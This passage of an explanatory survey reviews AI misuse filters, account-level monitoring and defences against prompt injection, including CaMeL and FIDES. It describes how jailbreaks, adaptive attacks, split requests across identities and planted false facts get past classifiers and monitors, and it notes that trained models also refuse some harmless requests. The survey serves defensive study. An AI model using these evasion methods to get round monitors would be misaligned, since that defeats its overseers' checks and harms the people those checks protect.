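The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier it was developed from. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a strategy that got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

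Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as a large drop from 0.38%, the rate for the original 2025 system. But the version of the separate filters in the table refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one does. The last step mainly reduced the compute needed.

"No universal jailbreak" also means only that none turned up in this programme. None turned up for the two-stage cascade either, yet expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Testers have since broken other safeguards faster. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that British government testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that June with deliberately cautious safeguards, accepting that they would sometimes block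 harmless requests.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) raises a different criticism, about what such tests count. It compares how often monitors catch harmful requests that the model would refuse with how often they catch those it would answer. With the monitors set to flag 1% of harmless requests, each caught the refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as the answered ones. Of 344 requests that the model answered only when they were worded more mildly, each monitor missed between 153 and 321. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one pair out of 21. The study did not test Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic's red-teamers did count only attacks that got real answers. But the study also found that the protected model itself treats a mildly worded request as less harmful, so a probe on that model's activations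 may well make the same mistake.

### When 0.05% becomes 1%

The 0.05% counts everything the system would have refused during a month of real traffic, including any genuine attacks, so the rate of false alarms can't be higher than that. For one exchange it is negligible. Over a conversation of 20 exchanges, if the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

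or about 1%. An agent that works through 200 exchanges would hit a false alarm nearly 10% of the time. At the 2025 system's rate of 0.38%, even the 20-exchange conversation would have a 7% chance of interruption.

Treating false alarms as independent is convenient but probably inaccurate. A toxicologist's questions look suspicious far more often than a novelist's, so false alarms will be concentrated among certain users. Fewer users will encounter one than the formula predicts, but those who do will encounter them repeatedly.

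A developer can instead set the false-alarm limit for the whole conversation. To keep a 20-exchange conversation at 0.05%, each exchange may contribute only about 0.0025%, so the filter has to flag less readily. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests monitors that reread the conversation so far at each turn, with a threshold that controls false alarms over the entire sequence. The threshold kept false alarms within the limit in every case, but that did not guarantee detection. On conversations in which people had tried over several turns to get harmful answers, monitors using Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. On single-turn exchanges, a classifier trained for this kind of running judgement caught nearly all.

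### Counting the flags

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated attack had got past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues explain in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that the attack is hard to stop in any single interaction but raises many flags during its search, so they recommend examining flags across many interactions. The Institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and expects that the repeated flags would have led to a ban on an ordinary account. It tested the classifiers alone, so its result doesn't show how they would perform if someone were also monitoring the account.

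A search like this is persistence rather than an input chain, but defending against it also requires a record of earlier exchanges, because one flag is only weak evidence of misuse while three are strong evidence. If 0.05% of a user's innocent exchanges raise a flag at random, the chance of exactly three flags in 20 exchanges is about one in seven million. This again assumes that the user isn't, for example, a toxicologist, which a reviewer with access to the account can often determine.

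Refusals can also show an attacker which filter blocked a request. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested an attack designed for layered defences that depended on this information. It succeeded on 71% of a set of dangerous questions, against a pipeline of filters that had stopped every conventional attack. They advise developers to make all refusals look alike and take equally long, so that nobody can tell which layer blocked the request. They also advise against using publicly available models, or close relatives of them, as filters, and recommend testing the layers together against attacks made for the whole pipeline. Their own pipeline was a research system with smaller models than commercial ones, but they let it block 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for a real product.

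If all refusals look the same, an attacker can't tell which layer refused but still learns that the request was refused. A monitor that never blocks anything reveals neither. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude replies with a few structured tokens indicating whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, while flagging 1% of harmless ones. Because these rates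 are measured against the stronger classifier's judgments, they don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

A 1% false-alarm rate is tolerable for sorting cases in the background but would be far too high for blocking, since 20 independent exchanges would carry an 18% chance of interruption. A Chinese account of the work, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that self-assessment used as a live barrier only cut attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered it and try again. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety staff. One such investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer.

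### From one message to many accounts

The wider the unit a filter judges, the more kinds of combination it can catch and the more the provider has to keep.

| What the filter judges | What it can catch | What stays out of sight | What the provider must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message | Plainly forbidden text | Meaning that depends on another text | Nothing after the check |
| An exchange | An answer that is harmful only in the light of its question | Harm spread over several answers | The exchange, while the model writes |
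| A conversation | Gradual escalation; a request split over several turns | The user's other conversations | The conversation so far |
| An account | Repeated flags; parts requested on different days | The user's other accounts | Days or weeks of linked history |
| Many accounts | Coordinated campaigns | Whatever happens outside the service | Recent traffic from everyone |

The rows overlap in practice. Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates an answer in its full conversational context, so it already covers part of the conversation row. But checking whether an answer is harmful given what came before is different from checking whether several acceptable answers add up to something unacceptable.

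Several recent research systems attempt the harder task of judging the whole exchange. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a study of split requests, reviews three of them. DecomposedHarm accumulates the dialogue as it goes. TurnGate looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability, which is the right moment to refuse because everything before it may have been innocent. Paranoid Monitors uses one component to keep track of the exchange and another to judge it. The reported results are positive for all three, and in each case the monitor sees the entire history over which the user collects answers. The study examines what happens when the answers instead go to identities that the provider cannot connect. A coalition pooling its answers can then look the same as several independent users, and improving the monitor's judgement will not reveal which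 identities are connected.

A provider can try to detect attacks without knowing who sent each request. *TwinGate* (2026) treats all requests to a service as one stream with no names, session numbers or addresses, and checks each new request against the stream's history. Most of these requests are harmless, and many resemble each other, which makes the problem harder than in image recognition, where the idea of comparing queries began. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out that only attackers sent an image classifier many near-identical queries, while ordinary users of a language model often send similar requests. The monitor therefore has to find groups of similar requests and then decide whether each group is harmful. The study also concludes that grouping similar requests will not stop an attacker who adapts to it.

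*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups earlier conversations by similarity and consults the most relevant groups before it judges a new one. The researchers tested it on 50 cyberattack tasks spread over many conversations, mixed with ten times as many harmless ones. The monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the campaigns and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that did not consult earlier conversations caught 75% of the campaigns and refused something in 2.7% of harmless conversations. The stateful monitor also caught campaigns after fewer harmful steps.

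Memory helps by roughly six to twelve percentage points here. The scoring was lenient, because a campaign counted as caught if the monitor denied any one of its harmful requests. False alarms are the larger problem. At a rate of 2.7%, the monitor would interrupt 27,000 of every million harmless conversations, and real attacks are surely much rarer than one conversation in eleven. A provider could tolerate such a monitor if it sent cases to a reviewer, as self-assessment does, but hardly if it refused people immediately. The researchers write that it "helps to catch but does not solve" the problem.

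Published cases give some idea of what account-level review is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. An actor carries out this kind of operation over many exchanges, and much of the work would look like ordinary programming in any one of them. These are the cases Anthropic found and considered notable, so we can't use them to estimate what share it missed.

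Coverage can also fail because a filter is not switched on for a conversation, however much of it the filter could read. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months the classifiers did not run on the exchanges of contractors who were giving feedback on Anthropic's models.

### Who keeps the history

A filter that judges single exchanges can delete each one right after checking it. A filter that covers several exchanges needs a record of them, but many companies had chosen their AI provider on the promise that it would keep none. Under this arrangement, called "zero data retention", the provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Law firms and banks, for example, are often not allowed to leave clients' secrets with an outside company.

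Anthropic ended that arrangement for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period, on the ground that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain circumstances, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. These controls limit who can read the data, but some customers cannot accept the provider holding it at all.

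By September the company had a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes that the customer store the record in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automatic systems scan a rolling window of it. The systems send flags to the customer's security staff, and no Anthropic employee reads the content. The product reached public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, notes that the alerts contain no prompts or answers.

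OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. It differs in that OpenAI acts on the alerts. The company receives a narrow signal giving the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide on enforcement. A customer who thinks the system made a mistake can choose to show OpenAI the relevant content.

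A customer such as a bank needs an alert to its own security team if a thief is using an employee's stolen password, or if an agent has started breaking into systems on its own. That alert is much less useful if the customer is misusing the model, and then a signal to the provider is the better safeguard. But a provider that sees only "cyber, high severity" will struggle to distinguish an attacker from a company testing its own defences. It must either trust the classifier or ask the customer, whose answer it can do little to check.

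Besides helping to catch particular users, stored records can be used to retrain filters, which become less effective as attackers' methods change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) measured this benefit using ten months of dated conversations. Retraining a detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. Anthropic has ruled out using its enterprise customers' stored conversations in this way, so its filters will not learn from the traffic under the strictest privacy terms, even if some of the most sophisticated misuse turns out to be there.

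## Training a model to tell instructions from data

An assistant can refuse an emailed instruction to forward some invoices only if it recognises that the instruction comes from a stranger. Developers have tried several ways to make models recognise this, some of which change the model's weights and others only the text it receives. In all of them, the model still determines which instructions it follows.

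### Ranking instructions by source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed training models to prioritize instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above any from a third party.

A model should still follow some lower-ranked instructions. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, for example, it should do so. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the developer had made the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They treated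 every instruction in a web page or search result as conflicting.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users or tool outputs. It reports that the model's defence against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%, and that its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

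A newer OpenAI paper by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), *IH-Challenge*, states the ranking as a formal rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that the *i*-th role would accept, counting down from the highest. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

Suppose the developer limits replies to 100 words, the user wants them entirely in Danish, and the plumber asks for English by email. Only short Danish replies satisfy the first two instructions, so the model should ignore the plumber's request. But if the user had not mentioned a language, the request would conflict with nothing, and under the rule the model would follow it. Replying in English would be harmless, but the model would also follow an order to forward invoices, since that doesn't conflict with the word limit either. The rule therefore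 protects against a stranger's order only if someone with a higher rank has ruled that order out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* rules out such orders in general by giving tool output no authority by default.

The application attaches the ranks reliably, but no program computes the sets. The model has learned to produce answers that usually fall inside them.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes only the prompt, not the model's weights. The application puts markers around untrusted text, and the developer instructs the model to treat the marked text as information. Because spotlighting requires no training, it is inexpensive and easy to add to an existing product.

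Spotlighting depends on the same ability it is meant to provide. The model has to give the developer's instruction about the markers more weight than any instruction in the untrusted text between them, and nothing outside the model enforces this.

### Structured queries and preference training

StruQ, short for "structured queries", resembles the parameterised queries that solved SQL injection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) explains that the developer adds special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark the instruction, the data and the response. The application deletes these tokens from incoming data, so an outsider cannot insert a genuine marker. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples with and without planted instructions, and it learns to answer only the instruction that is marked as one.

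In StruQ, a program deletes the markers, which is an improvement on spotlighting. However, a database also guarantees that a value continues to be treated as a value after it arrives, and StruQ relies only on the model's training for this.

SecAlign keeps the markers and changes the training. Each example pairs a contaminated input with two answers, one that does the user's task and one that follows the planted instruction. StruQ's training makes the good answer more probable. SecAlign uses a method called direct preference optimisation, which widens the gap between the two answers. For one pair, the training minimises

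−log σ(β(Δ₁ − Δ₂)),

where Δ₁ is the change in the good answer's log-probability since training began, Δ₂ is the same for the bad answer, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If both answers start at 40%, training might take the good one to 80% and the bad one to 0.04%. As with refusal training, the bad answer becomes unlikely rather than impossible.

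### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model *g* as a function of an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and add a short question *x*, the probe, to one or the other. The separation score is the average of

*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*)),

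where *D* measures how different the two distributions of answers are. A model that simply joins instruction and data into one text behaves the same in both cases and scores zero.

It is impossible to compare all the answers a model might give, so the practical version looks for a telltale word. In one example, the model judges whether a sentence about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" doesn't belong in an answer about the sentence, so if it appears, the model has answered the probe. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and answers 20 of those 80 when they are in the data too. It ignored the other 60 in the data, so its separation score is 60/80, or 75%. Its usefulness score is 80%, the share of probes it answered in the instruction.

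Nine models had separation scores between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 such tests. More capable models tended to score lower than weaker ones from the same family, perhaps because they can manage both tasks at once. Zverev and colleagues then tried three remedies on the seven open models.

| Remedy | Average separation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several hand-written prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
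| Prompt found by automatic optimisation | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the separation problem but made the models worse at answering probes they should have answered. GPT-4 was an exception to this trade-off. A prompt that marked the data, much as spotlighting does, raised its separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and its usefulness from 83.3% to 96.6%. However, GPT-4 had helped write the test, which may have given it an advantage, and it still answered roughly 400 probes that it should not have answered.

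These models are old, and the test used the user's message as the data slot, although developers train models to obey users. The probes were also innocent questions, not designed to get past a defence, so a score of 95% does not measure security. Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a different architecture. *ASIDE* (2025) follows this up by rotating the vectors that represent data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction and in a document. Separation scores improved even without safety training, though the model still has to learn how to use the difference.

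### Attackers who know the defence

StruQ and SecAlign reported success rates near zero for most attacks, but tested mainly with one planted instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia and colleagues repeated the tests with many tasks. They also used optimised attacks, in which a program uses the model's weights to search for effective wording, and versions of those attacks adapted to the defence.

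The first number in each table cell is for a set of language tasks such as spam detection, and the second is for multiple-choice exam questions. All scores run from 0 to 1. The attack scores measure how well the model carried out the attacker's task.

| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary tasks, no attack | Hand-written attack | Optimised attack | Optimised and fitted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
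| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences worked well against hand-written attacks, which many real attackers would use. SecAlign also held up better than StruQ under optimisation. The optimisation columns cover only 50 and 25 cases, and an outsider doesn't have the weights of a closed commercial model. The loss of usefulness is harder to dismiss because it affects every user, even when no one attacks.

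GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy, remained useful, scoring 0.71 and 0.73. But the hierarchy gave hardly any protection on this test. The hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75, so the model did the attacker's tasks about as well as it did tasks of the same kind for a user.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this kind, on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three defences relied on prompts, three on training, four on filters and two on a secret the attacker was assumed not to know. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, using automated search, reinforcement learning or the model's gradients, with no limit on computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

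Most of the twelve defenses were first reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The attack success rate against Spotlighting rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. StruQ failed in every case tested. For Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

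The tests differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues also tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A 96% rate under those conditions is weak evidence of what share of malicious emails in an ordinary inbox would succeed. It does show that the original near-zero figures measured resistance to a particular list of attacks.

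### Training against an attacker that adapts

Nasr and colleagues point out that in earlier work on image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, and models became meaningfully robust only when a program kept searching for new attacks against the current version of the model during training. OpenAI's recent work on the instruction hierarchy takes this approach.

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini simple tasks with a higher-ranked rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model, without safety training, wrote a lower-ranked message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested it, and revised it within a fixed budget. A short program then checked whether the final answer obeyed the rule and rewarded GPT-5-Mini if it did. Because a program checked the answer, GPT-5-Mini couldn't earn rewards by persuading a judge.

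The model could have done well by refusing everything, so Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these requests out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success.

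| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the new training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the new training, with a monitor on its answers | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The trained model resisted 100% of an internal set of prompt injections against agents, up from 44%, and 91% of a public set, up from 88%. It did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where it beat an older OpenAI model 66% of the time instead of 71%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version, and the attacker's success rate kept rising throughout its training. The human testers worked on the same types of task used in training, so their results may not apply to an agent that reads email.

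Even so, this is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the 2025 studies that training is pointless. Later models resist far better than the ones Jia and colleagues tested, and an attack that needs hundreds of attempts gives an account-level monitor many more chances to detect it. Narisetty and colleagues argue for enforcing security outside the model but accept that defences inside it have value as one layer. They object that such defences come with no guarantee, and the rising attack success rate in OpenAI's own test supports them. The importance of a guarantee depends on what the agent can do. A 7% failure rate against determined attackers may be acceptable for a chatbot that must not reveal a game's secret word, but it is hardly acceptable for an agent that can move money.

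### More examples of the same thing

Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (November 2026) that agents retrained on a larger collection of injection attacks were easier to hijack. The finding comes from *PIPETTE* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues compared two automated attack tools as sources of training data. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

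He and his colleagues used reinforcement learning to retrain a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on both copies in 40 other tasks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the bigger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. Training on the bigger collection also gave worse results in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or another training method. But the difference in each of those three was only one or two tasks, so nearly all the evidence that the bigger collection is worse comes from the first comparison.

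The comparison is between two trained agents. It does not show that training made either of them weaker than an untrained one, especially since, as Zorz notes, the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size.

He and colleagues think the likely cause is a lack of variety. An attack tool earns a reward for each success, so it tends to reuse a trick that works. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, which a tool can change without changing the trick. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist little besides that trick.

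Researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked, then condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies. Another model graded how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the grade levelled off at about 0.2, and for PISmith it stopped improving early. The researchers then built a tool that is rewarded extra for strategies not yet on the list, and its collection reached about 0.6. Agents trained with their full method, which also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, had worst-case hijacking rates between 0% and 10% on the 40 tasks. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%.

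*AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct case, in which adding machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Where an attack arrives also matters. *AutoPI* cites a project in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted.

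### A recipe and a refund

Even a model that ignored every instruction in the data slot would handle some requests badly. Suppose a user gives a kitchen assistant a recipe from a website and asks it to follow the steps, setting the oven and timers. The recipe consists almost entirely of instructions written by a stranger. A model trained to ignore instructions in data would fail at the task, and the separation score would count any step a model did follow as an error. If the developer moves the recipe into the instruction slot instead, the whole text gains the user's authority, including an instruction near the end to buy a set of knives.

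The user has in effect authorized the model to follow the recipe's instructions for the oven and the timers, but not any instruction to use a credit card. An "instruction" or "data" label can't express this limit, because the limit depends on what the text would have the model do.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make, whether or not it contains an order. Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The agent also has to read the buyer's evidence, which falsely states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. That statement is an injection even though it contains no order and the user did ask for a refund, because the buyer has no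 authority over the amount. If the task had been to report the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage would not be an injection, because the buyer is the right source for those reasons.

A false fact of this kind can work as part of an input chain. The user's request is legitimate, the evidence contains no instruction for a filter to find, and the agent issues the wrong refund only when it combines the two.

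Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering and built a benchmark of 90 cases, set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. For each case they wrote planted texts meant to cause the same harmful result in different ways. Some state the attacker's goal directly, while others misstate a rule, the available options, the consequences of an action, the meaning of a figure or the current facts. The table gives success rates averaged over five models.

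| Defence | All attacks | Attacker's goal stated | False current facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| Detecting and removing injections | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% |

Spotlighting made no real difference against false facts, as one would expect, because it tells the model to treat the text as information, and a false fact is information. Zhang and colleagues expect hierarchy training, StruQ and SecAlign to have the same weakness, but did not test them separately.

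The agents resisted most attacks even without a defence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 explicitly resisted, they nearly always cited the record that the user had named as decisive. They were less likely to point out manipulation when a text misstated facts than when it stated a goal. In every case the user specified which source should decide the matter. Real users often leave that out, so agents may do worse in ordinary use. On the other hand, the benchmark always pairs a false claim with a task that depends on it, whereas an outsider who plants one in a real document can't be sure such a task will come up.

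## Enforcing isolation outside the model

Training can make a model much less likely to follow instructions from untrusted sources, but attackers who adapt to the training have kept finding wording that works. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes be misled, and restrict what it can do when that happens. Narisetty and colleagues argue that once a model has tools, prompt injection is a problem of authorisation rather than content. With tools, a misled model can delete a record or move money as well as produce bad text. These actions require a tool call, which a program placed between the model and its tools can refuse, regardless of what the model has read.

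### Three rules from the 1970s

Such a program is a reference monitor. James Anderson described the idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the natural place for it is the tool call, because a call has a name and separate arguments, such as a recipient and a message, which a short program can compare with a policy.

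The policy usually follows the principle of least privilege, which means each program gets only the permissions its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included this principle in their 1975 list of rules for protecting information. An assistant checking whether the plumber has confirmed for Thursday doesn't need the payment tool, so the monitor should block calls to that tool.

The third rule is that low-trust data may not authorise an agent to take a high-trust action. It applies a model that Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads low-trust data drops to the level of that data and may not change anything at a higher level. If the assistant has read a stranger's email, it can no longer decide to forward the invoices.

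Taken literally, Biba's rule would also stop the assistant from answering the plumber, since it has to read his email first. The designs differ mainly in how they still let useful work continue.

### Two models, one without tools

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the assistant into two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and selects which tools to call, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The program that connects them stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as "summary 1". The privileged model can then pass a named answer to a tool without receiving its contents.

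A planted instruction can still cause harm by making the quarantined model return a wrong answer. Suppose the plan is to send a contract to whatever address the quarantined model finds in an email. If planted text supplies a different address, the assistant follows its plan exactly and sends the contract to the wrong person. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the two models but also tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how CaMeL works.

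### A meeting time and a reply

Suppose a user asks, "Find the meeting time in Ines's latest email and reply to her that I'll be there." The privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything opens the email. In words, the program is:

1. Get the latest email from Ines and call it *message*.
2. Ask the quarantined model when the meeting is, give it the text of *message*, accept only a time of day, and call the answer *time*.
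3. Send the sender of *message* a reply consisting of "I'll be there at" and *time*.

An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. The tags on *message* show that it came from an email that Ines and the user may read. The program computes *time* from *message*, so *time* inherits those tags.

Before step 3, the interpreter passes the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that returns "allow" or "deny". A sensible policy for outgoing mail might require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message, and that the address come from either the user or the mail system's record of the sender. Both conditions hold here, so the reply goes out.

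Now suppose that Ines's email quotes an outsider's text, which contains an instruction to forward the user's other mail.

| What the planted text might try to change | Can it? |
|---|---|
| Which tools the assistant calls | No, the program already lists them |
| Which other emails it reads | No, the program contains no such step |
| Who receives the reply | No, the address comes from the sender field |
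| The time stated in the reply | Yes, to any other time of day |
| Whether a reply goes out at all | Possibly, if the quarantined model returns no usable time |

The user may therefore promise to attend at the wrong hour, but the other mail stays where it is.

The result depends on how the user phrases the request. If the user asks for a reply to be sent to "the address she gives in the email", the quarantined model has to find that address in the text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a plan like this and shows that the address keeps its untrusted label when it reaches the mail tool. The policy can then block the call or require the user to confirm it.

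Branches in the program give an attacker a little more influence. If the program says to decline any meeting before nine, an attacker can make the assistant decline by supplying a false time. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach, because the user's request had already produced both branches. That is a fair definition of the guarantee, though the user can still miss a meeting as a result.

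### What CaMeL costs

Most tests of these designs use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks are set in an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the workplace-chat program Slack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and none of the injection attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

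Part of the loss arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so developers must document the exact format of every output in advance. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the model's Python also excludes recursive functions and any functions the model defines itself. Some requests don't contain enough information for a plan. If the user says "do the things on the list Ines sent", the steps are in an email that the privileged model is not allowed to read.

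### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES uses information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and restricts what the labelled data may influence or reach.

FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the system combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

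In the simplest version of this scheme, the whole conversation takes on the label of everything in it, so a single untrusted email makes it untrusted and the monitor blocks every consequential action afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables. The planning model sees only the variables' names, so its conversation remains trusted and it can make a trusted call with an untrusted argument. If a user asks the model to send Ben a summary of some emails, the user has chosen the action and the recipient, and the emails affect only the text. A policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

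Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says. If the user wants a calendar entry whenever someone proposes a meeting, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the planner only that answer. One bit is too small to carry an instruction, so the policy may allow the planner to act on it. An attacker can still change a "no" to a "yes" and supply the details of a false meeting, but can't make the planner send a bank transfer instead.

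In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks really succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system completed without attacks.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
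| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

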